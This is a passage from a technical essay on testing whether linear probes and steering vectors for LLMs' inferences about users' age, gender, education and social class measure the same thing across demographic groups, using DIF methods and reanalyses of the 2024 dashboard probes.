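If the probes are meant to measure users' real education and researchers have reliable records of it, they can skip the factor model. Instead, they can regress each probe's raw score on education, group and their product. The coefficient on group estimates the difference in intercepts between groups, and the coefficient on the product estimates the difference in loadings.

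A test for DIF looks at each probe separately and can use its yes-or-no output. Logistic regression models the log odds that the probe labels a user a graduate:

log odds = β₀ + β₁M + β₂G + β₃MG

G is the group, coded 0 or 1, and M is the variable on which researchers match users, either their known education or a score from the other probes. β₂ measures uniform DIF, and β₃ measures non-uniform DIF. To test these coefficients, researchers compare a constrained model, which fixes them at zero, with a free model, which estimates them. *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026) gives the test statistic as G² = 2 ln(L_v/L_c), where L_v and L_c are the likelihoods of the free and constrained models. If there is no DIF, G² approximately follows a χ² distribution.

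Synthetic conversations are easy to generate, so samples can be large enough to make trivial differences statistically significant. Researchers should therefore set a minimum effect size in advance. The minimum they choose can change the result. *Ordinal measurement invariance of three retained GAEU-1 dimensions* compared university students in Chile and Ecuador and found statistically detectable DIF in eight of 15 questionnaire items. None of the items reached the planned threshold of 0.02 on a measure of improved fit, but one would have failed with a threshold of 0.01.

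The Mantel–Haenszel procedure needs no regression model. Researchers sort users into strata with the same level of the matching variable, and count how often the probe says "graduate" in each group. In a given stratum, let R₁ and R₀ be the numbers of "graduate" and "non-graduate" outputs in the reference group, F₁ and F₀ the same numbers in the group under study (called the focal group), and T the total. The common odds ratio is

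α = Σ(R₁F₀/T) / Σ(R₀F₁/T)

A ratio of 1 means that matched users have the same odds of a "graduate" reading in both groups. Educational Testing Service (ETS) converts the ratio to the delta scale, Δ = −2.35 ln α, where negative values mean that the item disadvantages the focal group. Henninger, Debelak and Strobl (2022) describe ETS's three classes of DIF in *A New Stopping Criterion for Rasch Trees*. DIF is negligible (A) if |Δ| is at most 1 or Δ is not significantly different from zero, large (C) if |Δ| is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1, and medium (B) otherwise.

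When the matching variable is itself a sum of probe scores, biased probes contaminate it. The usual remedy is purification, which means running the test, dropping the flagged probes from the sum, and running the test again. Henninger and colleagues firmly recommend some form of this. The probe under test always stays in the sum, even if an earlier round flagged it.

*Beyond the Score*, an account of bias checks on medical board exams, cites a recommended minimum of 200 people in each group. Researchers with smaller groups can get cut-offs by simulation. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), which tested a safety benchmark with AI models as the test-takers, simulated 5,000 datasets without DIF to find how large the statistic becomes by chance. Its stricter cut-off takes the largest value from each simulated set of tests and uses the 95th percentile of those values, which guards against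 false alarms when researchers test many items at once.

### An invented example

The following numbers are made up. An education probe labels a user as a graduate when its raw score is above zero. The construct ξ is the user's real education, coded 1 for college graduates and 0 for others. The noise in the score follows a standard logistic distribution, so the probability of a "graduate" label is σ(τ_g + λ_g ξ), where σ is the logistic function.

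| Group | Intercept | Loading | Graduates labelled "graduate" | Non-graduates labelled "graduate" | Mean score if 60% are graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 2 | 73% | 27% | 0.2 |
| B | −2 | 2 | 50% | 12% | −0.8 |
| C | −1 | 1 | 50% | 27% | −0.4 |

Groups A and B have equal loadings but unequal intercepts, so the probe passes the metric test and fails the scalar one. If 60 per cent of each group are graduates, the probe labels 55 per cent of A and 35 per cent of B as graduates, and the mean scores differ by one point. Both differences come entirely from the unequal intercepts. The problem would be hard to detect from accuracy, because with equal numbers of graduates and non-graduates, the probe is right about 73 per cent of the time in A and 69 per cent in B.

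With 100 users in each combination of group and education, the Mantel–Haenszel calculation for A and B is

α = (73×50/200 + 27×88/200) / (27×50/200 + 73×12/200) ≈ 2.7

On the delta scale this is about −2.3, with a standard error of 0.56. Its absolute value is over 1.5 and significantly greater than 1, so the DIF counts as large. With only 25 users in each combination, the standard error would double, and the same bias would count as medium because it would no longer be significantly greater than 1.

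Group C fails the metric test. The probe gives C's non-graduates the same scores as A's but detects fewer of C's graduates. If both groups have the same share of graduates, the gap between their mean scores equals that share. It is 0.6 if 60 per cent have degrees and 0.2 if 20 per cent do, so adding the same constant to every score in C can't remove the gap in both cases.

The Mantel–Haenszel statistic is misleading here because it averages over the strata. For A and C it is about −1.2, a medium effect, but the non-graduates face no bias and the graduates' log odds are a full unit too low, so the average describes neither group. If C's intercept were −0.5 instead, the probe would overrate its non-graduates by half a unit and underrate its graduates by the same amount. The two errors would cancel and the statistic would be zero. Logistic regression would still find a difference in loadings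 of −1, so researchers should run both tests.

### Where the true level comes from

The example assumes that the researchers know every user's education. Li and colleagues argue that nobody can recover a construct from text without outside information or assumptions. Their proof assumes that the construct and the nuisance factors, such as topic and style, are independent and normally distributed. Rotating them into one another then leaves the distribution of documents unchanged, so a score that mixes education with style fits the data as well as one that measures only education. They recommend starting from documents that experts agree are high, low or borderline on the construct. For education, these might be conversations with a professor, someone who left school at sixteen, and someone who dropped out of college in the final year.

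Role-played conversations only appear to avoid the problem. If a language model gives educated women a plainer vocabulary than educated men, the women's conversations contain less evidence of education, and the probe will underestimate their education. The test would correctly detect DIF, but the DIF would reflect how one language model portrays women.

Garg provides some evidence on how much the generating model matters. Garg trained the text-only baseline on the 2024 role-played conversations from GPT-3.5 and tested it on those from Llama 2. It identified age with 88 per cent accuracy, gender with 76 per cent and socioeconomic status with 90 per cent. When Garg pooled the two sources, accuracy rose to 98, 92 and 96 per cent. Garg concludes that the baseline relies partly on the generating model's style.

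The drop overstates the effect of switching generators, though. A classifier trained and tested on Llama 2's conversations alone reached only 77 per cent for gender, so switching generators accounts for about one point of the drop there, compared with five for age and seven for socioeconomic status. Most of the drop for gender seems to come from the users in Llama 2's conversations giving fewer clues to their gender. This also complicates a test of invariance, because the loading of a gender probe would probably depend on which model wrote the conversations.

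Researchers can reduce the problem by having at least two models each write texts for every combination of attributes, and treating the choice of writing model as another grouping attribute. They could also run the same DIF tests on a text-only baseline. If the baseline shows the same gap between men and women as the probe, the wording is enough to explain the gap without any contribution from the language model under study.

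### Anchors and overlapping indicators

When the construct is the model's inference about the user, comparing groups requires an anchor, meaning items assumed to be unbiased across groups. *Anchor Point Selection* notes that psychometricians haven't settled how many anchors to use or how to choose them. *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* warns that purification methods implicitly assume a fairly large set of unbiased items exists.

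The best anchor among the four education probes is probably the one for stated facts. When a user says she has a master's degree, there is less room for stereotypes than when the model has to guess from her hobbies. But this choice rests on an assumption that should be tested separately, for example by checking whether the model adapts its answers equally to men and women who state the same degree. The anchor also has to capture what the model infers about the user. A probe that only detects the words "master's degree" would look perfectly invariant but reveal little about that inference.

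Another difficulty is that factor analysis assumes the indicators are related only through the construct. Among users of the same group and education, the scores of probes j and k on a conversation have a covariance of

w_j·Σ_g w_k

where Σ_g is the covariance of the activations among those users. The factor model requires this to be zero. For two probes that take the same activations as input, there is no reason to expect that, and any shared variation will look like part of the construct.

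The training method can add to the problem. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) gave models prompts that each contained one Taiwanese student's answers to a questionnaire, for 272 students in all. They then trained probes on the models' activations to predict the same student's answers to six other questionnaires, using ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights. In nine models, the predicted traits correlated more strongly with each other than the students' actual traits did, with slopes from 1.38 to 1.77, where 1 would mean equal strength. A control with synthetic data showed that ridge regression can inflate these slopes by itself. Four education probes could likewise seem to share a strong common factor partly because of how they were trained.

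Taking each of the four indicators from a separate conversation would keep the quirks of any one conversation from affecting all four scores, although a user's writing habits still could. For example, the same person, real or simulated, would state her education in one conversation and show it only through vocabulary in another. Alternatively, the factor model could let the noise in some pairs of probes correlate, but four indicators leave only two degrees of freedom for these extra correlations.

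### Cosine similarity between probes

One shortcut is to train one education probe on men and another on women, and compare their weights. If the cosine between the two weight vectors is near 1, the probes seem to measure the same thing, and if it is near 0, they seem to measure different things. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of inference for six aspects of what it calls metacognition. The cosines between its probes averaged less than 0.06 in each of five models and never exceeded 0.25, which the paper takes as confirmation that the six aspects are structurally independent.

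The inference is unsafe because the cosine ignores how much the activations vary in each direction. The correlation between two probes' scores is

w_A·Σw_B / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B))

which equals the cosine only if Σ gives every direction the same variance and no two directions correlate. Suppose the activations have 100 times as much variance along one direction as along any other. Two probes of length 1 each have a weight of 0.3 on that direction, and put the rest on two unrelated directions. Their cosine is 0.09, yet their scores correlate at 0.91. The reverse can happen too. If one probe ignores the high-variance direction and another puts a weight of 0.31 on it, they can have a cosine of 0.95 and scores that correlate at only 0.29.

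Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a case of the first kind in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had Google's open model Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks as its default assistant and as six characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and a sadist. They used the choices to estimate how much each persona valued each of 6,000 tasks, then trained one probe per persona to predict these values from the model's activations. The weights of the seven probes were only weakly aligned, with an average cosine similarity of 0.09 and a maximum of 0.31. But each probe's predictions for the other personas correlated with those personas' own values at about 0.44 on average.

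Similar tastes could not fully explain this. The assistant's values and the evil persona's correlated at −0.15, so a probe that tracked only the assistant's preferences should have predicted the evil persona's choices slightly worse than chance. Instead, the assistant's probe correlated with those choices at 0.24. In all 42 ordered pairs of personas, the first persona's probe had a higher correlation with the second persona's choices than the two personas' values had with each other.

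The transfer was also biased toward the persona the probe was trained on. When Gilg and colleagues applied a probe trained on one persona to another, its predictions correlated at 0.67 with the first persona's values and at only 0.43 with the second's. The first correlation stayed at 0.67 after they controlled for the second persona's values. This resembles DIF, since tasks that the second persona values equally get different scores depending on how much the first persona values them, which should be irrelevant. Training on four personas instead of one, with the total held at 2,000 tasks, raised the average correlation on other personas from 0.49 to 0.71.

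None of this establishes equal loadings or intercepts, since rescaling or shifting a group's scores leaves its correlations unchanged. The estimated values have no common zero or unit across personas, so the experiment couldn't have compared intercepts. At most, the experiment supports something like configural invariance for characters the model plays, rather than for users.

However, probes barely transferred when Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned a much larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, into a sadist, which put the character in the weights rather than the prompt. Probes for the original and fine-tuned models each worked well on their own model, but the correlations on the other model were −0.10 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. Probes did transfer to fine-tuned characters in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, so the failure may depend on the size of the model, the character or the kind of training.

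Alpman and Altun give a similar warning, based on moving probes between models. Flexible maps matched the activations of two models more closely than a simple rotation did, but the probes worked less well after the move. A geometric match between two demographic groups is a reason to test a probe on both, but it can't replace the test.

### Baseline and slope for a steering vector

Adding αv to the activations raises a probe's score at the same layer by α(w·v), whoever the user is. Researchers therefore have to measure the model's answers, rather than that score, to find out whether steering works equally well for men and women.

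Suppose the outcome is whether an answer uses technical terms. For each group, researchers can fit

log odds = a_g + k_g α

over several strengths α, including zero and negative values. The baseline a_g corresponds to the intercept, and a difference between groups means that the model already treats them differently without steering. The slope k_g corresponds to the loading, and a difference means that the same push has more effect in one group. As with probes, log odds are a safer scale for this comparison than percentages.

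A steering vector can have the same tilt as a probe. If researchers subtract the average activation of non-graduates from that of graduates, and men make up a larger share of the graduates, v contains part of m_A − m_B, and steering towards "educated" also steers towards "male". Matched pairs avoid this. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) computes each vector as the average difference over 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. If both prompts in a pair come from a user of the same sex, m_g cancels within the pair. The paper's main argument is that behaviour doesn't identify a unique steering vector, because different vectors can have practically the same effects. Equal slopes would therefore be evidence about how a vector affects each group's answers, but not evidence that it is the model's own direction for education.

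Gilg and colleagues added the assistant's preference vector to the tokens of one task, subtracted it from those of another, and measured how often the model chose the first task. Going from the strongest negative to the strongest positive dose raised that share by 0.81 to 0.96, depending on the character. These figures are close to the maximum of 1, so the characters could respond quite differently to moderate doses and still produce similar figures. When only one of two harmless tasks was steered, adding the vector had little effect under the default assistant, which already valued most such tasks highly, and considerably more under the evil persona. Researchers who compare groups should therefore include moderate doses at which neither group's share is near 0 or 1.

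Gilg and colleagues express the steering dose as a fraction of the average length of the activations. If researchers computed that average separately for men and women, the same nominal dose could change the activations by different amounts, so they should use one average for everyone. Strong doses also make the text less coherent. In Gemma, coherence fell to about 90 per cent at a dose of 0.10. A group whose answers lose coherence at a lower dose could appear to respond differently to the trait. A random vector of the same length, which had no effect on choices in Gilg and colleagues' experiment, is a useful control for this.

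### The closest published studies

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run the whole sequence of tests, from configural invariance to DIF, on probes for user attributes. Several studies have run parts of it on related material.

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) studies invariance for language models that imitate particular people, but it analyses their questionnaire answers, not their activations. It replaces the factor model with a network model that tests whether items form the same clusters and play similar roles in them. Its stated reason is that simulated answers differ in spread from human ones, which makes equal intercepts and equal noise hard to achieve. This doesn't seem a good enough reason to drop the scalar test for probes, because a factor model allows the construct itself to vary more in one group than in another.

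*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) trains ridge probes on activations to predict how a demographic group actually answered opinion questions, and always evaluates them on a group absent from the training data. It also compares them with a baseline that ignores the group and predicts the average of the others. This is a demanding test of whether a probe carries over to new groups, but it measures success by how well the probe predicts a group's answers, which doesn't separate a wrong intercept from a wrong loading.

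Hsu and colleagues use the closest method, with several probes for each person and a human correlation matrix for comparison, but they analyse all the students together. They could repeat the analysis separately for the 150 women and 122 men in their sample, though both groups are smaller than the 200 recommended for Mantel–Haenszel tests.

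## The 2024 dashboard probes for age, gender, education and social class

Much of the later research on user-attribute probes builds on the probes that Chen and colleagues made in 2024 for a chatbot dashboard. During a chat, the dashboard displayed how Llama 2 appeared to represent the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and it let the user change that representation. When 19 people tried it, the readings were right more often for the men than for the women. This gap may reflect a failure of measurement invariance, but it could easily have other causes.

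### Training the probes

Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 role-play users with an assigned trait, which produced between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations for each attribute. They divided age into four categories (child, adolescent, adult and older adult), gender into two, education into three (some schooling, high school, and college and beyond) and socioeconomic status into three (lower, middle and upper).

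They trained two kinds of probe on these conversations. A reading probe uses the model's activations after an added prompt about the user, while a control probe uses those at the end of the user's message. The reading probes classified 94 to 98 per cent of conversations correctly and the control probes 91 to 96 per cent, and both were least accurate on gender.

Reading probes and control probes may not measure the same thing. A reading probe is applied after the model is asked about its user, and the question may lead the model to make an inference it wouldn't otherwise make. The probe could therefore detect an inference about education that doesn't affect the model's ordinary answers. A control probe reads the activations just before the model replies, so it is better for studying what influences the reply.

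A model's activations can also conflict with its answers. The LessWrong post *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it* describes age probes for a small model, Llama-3.2-3B. The probes were trained on 600 of the GPT-3.5 conversations, and some were 95 per cent accurate. But when asked outright which age group the user belonged to, the model nearly always answered "child", whatever the user's age. Steering the activations towards the correct age group improved the answers, so the probe's direction was evidently connected to the model's representation of age. To check the probe against the model's inference, a researcher would still have to decide whether the activations or the answers count as the inference.

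The cues in these conversations can be very obvious. In the same experiments, a message about liking dinosaurs and candy activated the "child" direction, and a request for things to do in retirement activated the direction for older adults. A commenter worried that the topic and the added prompt might leak the label to the probe. The topic can leak it, but the added prompt can't, because it is the same for every user.

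The role-play assigned only one attribute at a time, which is a more serious limitation for studying invariance. A user invented to have a college degree had no assigned gender, so the education conversations can't show whether the education probe measures the same thing in men and women. The role-play also left the user's other traits up to GPT-3.5. If it tended to portray graduates as men, the education probe would partly measure gender.

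### Steering the answers

To test whether the directions affect the model's behaviour, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions for each attribute and steered the model while it answered them. Steering succeeded on 80 to 100 per cent of the questions, depending on the case. These rates are rough because there were only 30 questions per attribute. A success rate of 80 per cent, or 24 of 30 questions, is compatible with a true rate of about 63 to 90 per cent.

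This is better evidence than the probes' accuracy that the model uses something like an estimate of its user, because we would have no particular reason to expect a direction that only summarised the wording to change the answers in the intended way. But it doesn't show that the direction represents only education.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, asked Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice questions about its user and counted how often steering flipped the answer. A steering vector computed from the raw activations flipped 21 per cent of answers, not much more than the 13 per cent for a random vector of the same length. Steering with a compressed version of the activations, which they had trained to reproduce the model's own answers about the user, flipped 78 per cent. It also flipped 37 per cent of answers about attributes it wasn't supposed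 to change.

These rates aren't comparable with those from 2024, which come from a different model's answers to ordinary questions. But the spillover could affect both experiments, so if the answers change after steering towards "college-educated", education may not be the only cause.

### Why the readings were more accurate for men

In the study with 19 users, the dashboard's readings were right 78 per cent of the time on average after six turns of conversation. Across all turns, they were right 70.4 per cent of the time for men and 58.6 per cent for women.

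The averages are poor evidence of DIF, if only because they include the gender probe itself. A gender probe that often misclassifies women as men is a bad probe, but its errors don't violate invariance when the construct is real gender. They also don't show whether the age and education probes work the same way for both sexes.

The gender probe alone could have produced the whole gap. If the averages gave equal weight to three attributes, and the probes for the other two were equally accurate for men and women, a 35-point difference in the gender probe's accuracy between men and women would produce it. With four attributes, the difference would have to be 47 points.

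A male default could plausibly cause a difference that large. Suppose the probe outputs "male" whenever a conversation contains no evidence of gender, and is otherwise 90 per cent accurate for both sexes. In the turns without evidence, it is right about every man and wrong about every woman. If these make up 37 per cent of all turns, gender accuracy is about 94 per cent for men and 57 per cent for women, a gap of 37 points. Early turns probably contain little evidence, and the readings were worse early on, since the average over all turns must lie between the men's 70.4 and the women's 58.6 per cent, well below the 78 per cent after six turns.

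Newer models seem to have a similar default. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) had Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, guess the traits of real people from their conversations with chatbots, and it guessed "male" too often. Kimi is a different model and was answering a direct question, so this result only makes a default in Llama 2 more plausible. Breaking down the dashboard's accuracy by turn would be a better test, because a gap caused by a default should shrink as women's conversations supply more evidence.

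The default to "male" could come from the model or from the probe. The model might treat users as men unless the conversation indicates otherwise, or the probe's constant might be too high for "male" even when the model has inferred no gender. One participant's experience points to the model. The dashboard showed the wrong gender for this person, and the chatbot's behaviour matched that gender. If the probe had misread the model, there would have been no particular reason for the answers to fit its mistake. So the probe may well have read the model's inference correctly, even though that inference was wrong. But this is only one case, and a chatbot that gave everyone the same stereotyped answers would sometimes match a wrong reading by chance.

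Differences in topic could also lower accuracy for women, and would affect the age and education probes as well. Neplenbroek and colleagues used PRISM, a dataset of 8,011 conversations between chatbots and 1,500 people from 75 countries who reported their own demographics. Women talked more about recipes, travel and planning for holidays and celebrations, and men more about elections, AI, sport and music. If a recipe request reveals less about someone's schooling than a question about machine learning, an education probe will be less accurate for women, even if it scores recipe requests from women and men the same way.

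This would count as DIF if the probe is meant to measure users' actual education, but it would need a different remedy from a probe that penalises feminine wording. Comparing men and women who discuss the same topic would remove a gap caused by topic but not one caused by wording.

Some evidence suggests that topic matters more than group, although it comes from the models' advice and not from probe readings. Neplenbroek and colleagues ended PRISM conversations with questions about what salary to request. When two users had discussed the same topic, the salaries Google's Gemma 3 12B recommended to them differed by $1,494 on average if the users belonged to the same demographic group and by $1,508 if they didn't. When the topics differed, the figures were $1,678 and $1,681. A different topic therefore added about $180 to the difference, compared with $3 to $14 for a different group.

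The gap may also reflect impact, meaning a real difference in age or education between the men and women in the study. If two of the nine women, and none of the men, belonged to an age group that the probe always misclassifies, the women's accuracy on age would be 22 points lower. Their average over three attributes would then fall by seven points, more than half of the observed gap, even if the probe were equally accurate for men and women of the same age.

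With so few people, the gap may also be due to chance. Suppose there were ten men and nine women, and that each of three readings had a 65 per cent chance of being right throughout a person's conversation and was otherwise wrong throughout. The standard error of the gap would then be about 13 points, which is larger than the 11.8-point gap itself. Readings that changed during a conversation would lower the standard error, but successive turns from the same person are far from independent, so counting every turn as a separate observation would make the result look much more certain than it is.

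Chen and colleagues did not publish the raw scores for each attribute. Even with those scores, 19 participants would be too few for a proper test of differential item functioning (DIF), which normally requires at least 200 people in each group.

### The missing non-binary category

The training data originally had a third gender category, non-binary. Chen, Wu and colleagues removed it after finding numerous problems in both the generated conversations and the resulting classifiers, as they explain in *What Kind of User Are You?*, a 2025 follow-up to the dashboard study. For example, non-binary gender identity was mixed up with sexual orientation.

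A probe that separates "non-binary" conversations from the rest partly by mentions of same-sex partners is measuring sexual orientation as well as gender identity. This resembles a failure of configural invariance, which requires the scores to reflect the same construct in every group, but nobody tested for one formally by fitting a factor model to several gender probes in each group. Adjusting the probe's intercept or rescaling its scores wouldn't help, because those corrections assume that it measures the right thing. The problem began with the conversations used to train the probe, so it is better evidence of how language models portray non-binary people than of how Llama 2 represents them.

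Removing the non-binary category made the remaining labels cleaner, but it didn't make the probes valid for non-binary users. The dashboard would still place a non-binary user on a scale from male to female, and it isn't clear what a correct reading would be. It would also show age and education scores for them, but no one could tell from the training data whether those scores mean the same thing as they do for men and women.

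The confusion could also affect the two remaining categories. If the role-playing models associate gender with orientation in general, a gender probe might score gay men differently from straight men. This would be DIF, with gender as the target attribute and orientation as the grouping attribute, because users of the same gender would get different scores depending on their orientation. Testing for it would require conversations in which gender and orientation vary independently.

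### More models and real Reddit users

The follow-up extended the work from Llama 2 to several open-weight chat models. Chen and colleagues say all of them contain a "user model", meaning directions in the residual stream that correspond to inferences about a user's gender, age, education and socioeconomic status. They acknowledge that the analysis is delicate because the cues are subtle and other variables can confound them.

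Their main argument uses causal mediation analysis, which tests whether one thing affects another through something in between. They used linear probes to measure how the user's attributes in the text changed the model's internal representation, then measured how changes to the representation affected the model's answers to 120 requests. Moving the activations along a probe's direction had the same effect on the answers as telling the model about the user in the prompt. As they gradually raised the represented socioeconomic status, the prices of the items the model suggested also changed gradually.

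The gradual change is useful evidence because steering that merely disrupted the model would be unlikely to produce it. Steering the representation and stating the attribute in the prompt have similar effects, but this doesn't quite establish that the prompt acts through the representation. The prompt might affect the answers by another route. A stricter test would keep the information in the prompt, hold the representation fixed, and check whether the answers still change.

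Group differences could also arise at either step of the mediation. The same evidence of a degree might shift the representation less when the user is a woman, or the same shift might change the answers less. An analysis that averages over all users can find strong effects at both steps and still miss either difference. Chen and colleagues examined the first step in more detail by deleting individual words from a user's message and recording how much the probe's reading changed. Comparing these changes between groups would come close to a test for DIF. A later study with replicated probes has changed individual cues in a similar way.

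The follow-up also tested gender probes on Reddit comments by people who had reported their own gender. The probes had learned only from role-played conversations, but they were right 89.5 per cent of the time without further training. This partly answers the complaint about invented users, because what the probes had learned from GPT-3.5's portrayal of women also applied to real women writing in a different format for a different audience.

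The comments come from PANDORA, a dataset of more than 10,000 Reddit users that *PANDORA Talks* (2020) introduced. A text-only classifier in the same paper reached 89.3 per cent on PANDORA's users, almost the same as the probes, so the probes may have found nothing more than the wording.

The comparison favours the text-only classifier, though, because it was trained on Reddit comments and the probes were not. *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) describes its training set as more than 30 million comments by 24,954 other Reddit users, half of them men and half women. The probes matched it without training on any Reddit data. A fair comparison would train a text-only classifier on the role-played conversations and test it on Reddit. If it also got close to 90 per cent, the Reddit result would be no evidence of a user model.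 If it did much worse, the result would be the best evidence so far that the gender probe detects something the language model has inferred.

The text-only classifier misclassified 14.4 per cent of women but only 8.1 per cent of men, a gap in the same direction as the one among the 19 dashboard users. The classifier used no language model, and its training set had equal numbers of men and women. So a probe can be less accurate for women simply because their writing is harder to classify.

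The errors also depended on users' personality types. This is closer to real DIF than the difference between the sexes, because people of the same gender got different readings depending on a trait the classifier wasn't meant to measure. Meredith suspected that second variables of this sort were behind most biased items. The follow-up's 89.5 per cent is an overall average, so we can't tell from it whether the probes share either problem.

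### How much the wording alone predicts

In October 2026, Garg reanalysed the role-played conversations to find out how much of the 2024 probes' accuracy the text could explain. The idea is to judge a probe's score against two reference points. The floor is the best score that a chosen set of simple inputs makes possible, and the ceiling is the best score possible from everything the model received. If T is the quantity that the probe predicts and O the simple inputs, the floor is

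ρ²_O = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

This is the share of the variation in T that someone who knew only O could explain. The ceiling ρ²_I has the same formula with the full input I in place of O. No probe can beat the ceiling, because the activations are computed from the input and can't contain more information about the user than the input does. The distance from floor to ceiling is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe with score R² recovers is

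U = (R² − ρ²_O) / (ρ²_I − ρ²_O)

U is near 0 when a probe does no better than the simple inputs, and near 1 when it captures nearly everything they miss.

For categories such as education, Garg used accuracy instead of R² and set the ceiling at 1. Garg gave a linear classifier the simple inputs, which were counts of single words, pairs of words, and runs of two to four characters.

| Attribute | Chance | Text-only baseline (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe | U, reading probe |
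|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 | −0.24 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.14 |

Every reading probe scores within the uncertainty of the text-only baseline, and every control probe scores below it. The baseline does about as well (0.91 to 0.98) when given only the user's half of each conversation, so it doesn't depend on the assistant's replies, which might have revealed the user's attributes if the assistant adapted to the user.

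The values of U are less precise than they look. The headroom for gender is only 0.08, so small errors in the floor change U a lot. U for gender would be 0.45 if the floor were at the bottom of its interval and zero if it were at the top. Garg therefore relies on directly comparing accuracies for these probes.

As Garg points out, none of this shows that Llama 2 lacks a model of its user. The role-playing models wrote the conversations to reveal the attribute, so anything that reads English competently should be able to recover it. A probe could reach about 95 per cent accuracy whether the language model forms a detailed picture of its user or only tracks vocabulary.

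The reanalysis casts less doubt on the steering results. A text-only classifier can predict that a user went to college, but its weights can't be added to Llama 2's activations to change an answer. A direction that changes answers on 24 or more of 30 questions is connected to how the model treats people, wherever the probe's accuracy comes from. Steering doesn't show whether the model's activations in ordinary conversations place users correctly along that direction.

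The Reddit result is relevant to that gap, and Garg's own approach gives a reason to take it seriously. Garg also reanalysed probes that separate true statements from false ones. On statements comparing the sizes of numbers, predictions based on wording alone were at least 97 per cent accurate, so a high score there was weak evidence that a probe had detected anything more than wording. But when the training statements compared numbers and the test statements were Spanish–English translations, predictions based on wording fell to chance, while the published probes still reached 97 per cent. Cues specific to one dataset usually stop working on another, so a probe that keeps working has probably found something more general.

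For user attributes, the nearest equivalent is the text-only baseline trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama 2's. It was 76 per cent accurate for gender, well below the 89.5 per cent that the follow-up's probes reached on Reddit. But the test sets differ, and a Reddit user's comments may contain more evidence of gender than a short invented chat.

These models probably represent their user's gender in some form, and that representation probably affects their answers. The case is weaker for age, education and social class, which have the steering evidence but no comparable test on real people. For education, Garg couldn't test the baseline across the two generating models, because the released data contain no education conversations from Llama 2.

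### Probes on ordinary conversations

Results on real chatbot conversations have been less encouraging than those from the Reddit test. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained new probes for Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B on two datasets of real users, with no person's conversations in both the training and the test data. They scored the probes with macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. The best probes reached about 0.40 when choosing among all of an attribute's categories, and about 0.70 when choosing between two categories of equal size. Most of them did only slightly better than guessing.

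Asking a stronger model directly didn't help with education. Kimi K2.6 named the right category in 33 per cent of PRISM conversations, no better than picking one of the three at random. Always naming the most common category would have been right about 60 per cent of the time.

The contrast with Reddit may be partly due to the amount of text. The Reddit users in the text-only classifier's training set had written about 1,200 comments each on average, while a PRISM probe uses a single conversation. People who announce their gender on Reddit may also mention it in their comments more often than most users do.

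The other likely reason is that real users rarely reveal their traits as plainly as invented ones do. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on prompts that began with an explicit cue to the user's trait, in imitation of an earlier probing study. In three models, these probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar prompts but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. The target on the natural conversations was the model's own multiple-choice answer about the user, so the drop doesn't mean that the probes were wrong about the users. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72, so the activations contained most of the information needed to predict those answers, but the probes trained on explicit cues had learned to rely on the wrong features of the activations.

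The 2024 role-played conversations fall between these two kinds of text, so the dashboard probes may have a milder version of the same problem. If men mention their degrees outright more often than women do, a probe that responds mostly to open statements would miss a larger share of female graduates than of male ones, even if the model inferred the same education for both.

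## What happens to a probe when one cue is changed

To find out which cues a probe relies on, researchers can change only one feature of a message and measure how much the score moves. The LessWrong post *What gives you away* (August 2026) applies this method to 48 neutral messages about everyday subjects such as travel, cooking and health. Single edits, such as adding an emoji or a typo, produced 520 pairs of messages. Probes on Llama-3.2-3B scored both messages in each pair for gender, age, education, socioeconomic status and mood. All but the mood probe were replicas of the 2024 dashboard probes.

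This kind of experiment measures how much changing one cue changes a probe's output on average. It helps explain how a difference between groups of users could arise, although it doesn't compare those groups.

### How far single edits moved the probes

Adding one emoji moved the gender probe's output by 0.62 logits (units of log odds) on average, compared with 0.035 for random edits. The post reports each effect as a z-score, which compares it with the effect of random edits. For gender, the z-scores were 23.4 for emojis, 14.2 for explicit statements about the user, 11.8 for emotional framing and 8.9 for slang. For education, more complex grammar had the largest effect of any change in style, at 7.2. Typos changed the predicted education category in 8 per cent of pairs, lowering it in all but one case. Swapping American for British spelling, or expanding "I'm" to "I am", had almost no effect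 on any probe.

The share of messages whose predicted category changes is a poor measure of an edit's strength, because it also depends on how close the messages were to the boundary. Emojis changed the predicted gender in 15 per cent of the relevant messages, always from male to female. But the probe gave a neutral message a 94 per cent chance of coming from a man, and a shift of 0.62 logits would lower that only to 89 per cent. The messages that changed category must have started nearer the boundary, or the emoji must have had a much larger effect on them. In a message about staying calm during turbulence, one emoji moved the prediction from 88 per cent male to 90 per cent female, a shift of about 4.2 logits.

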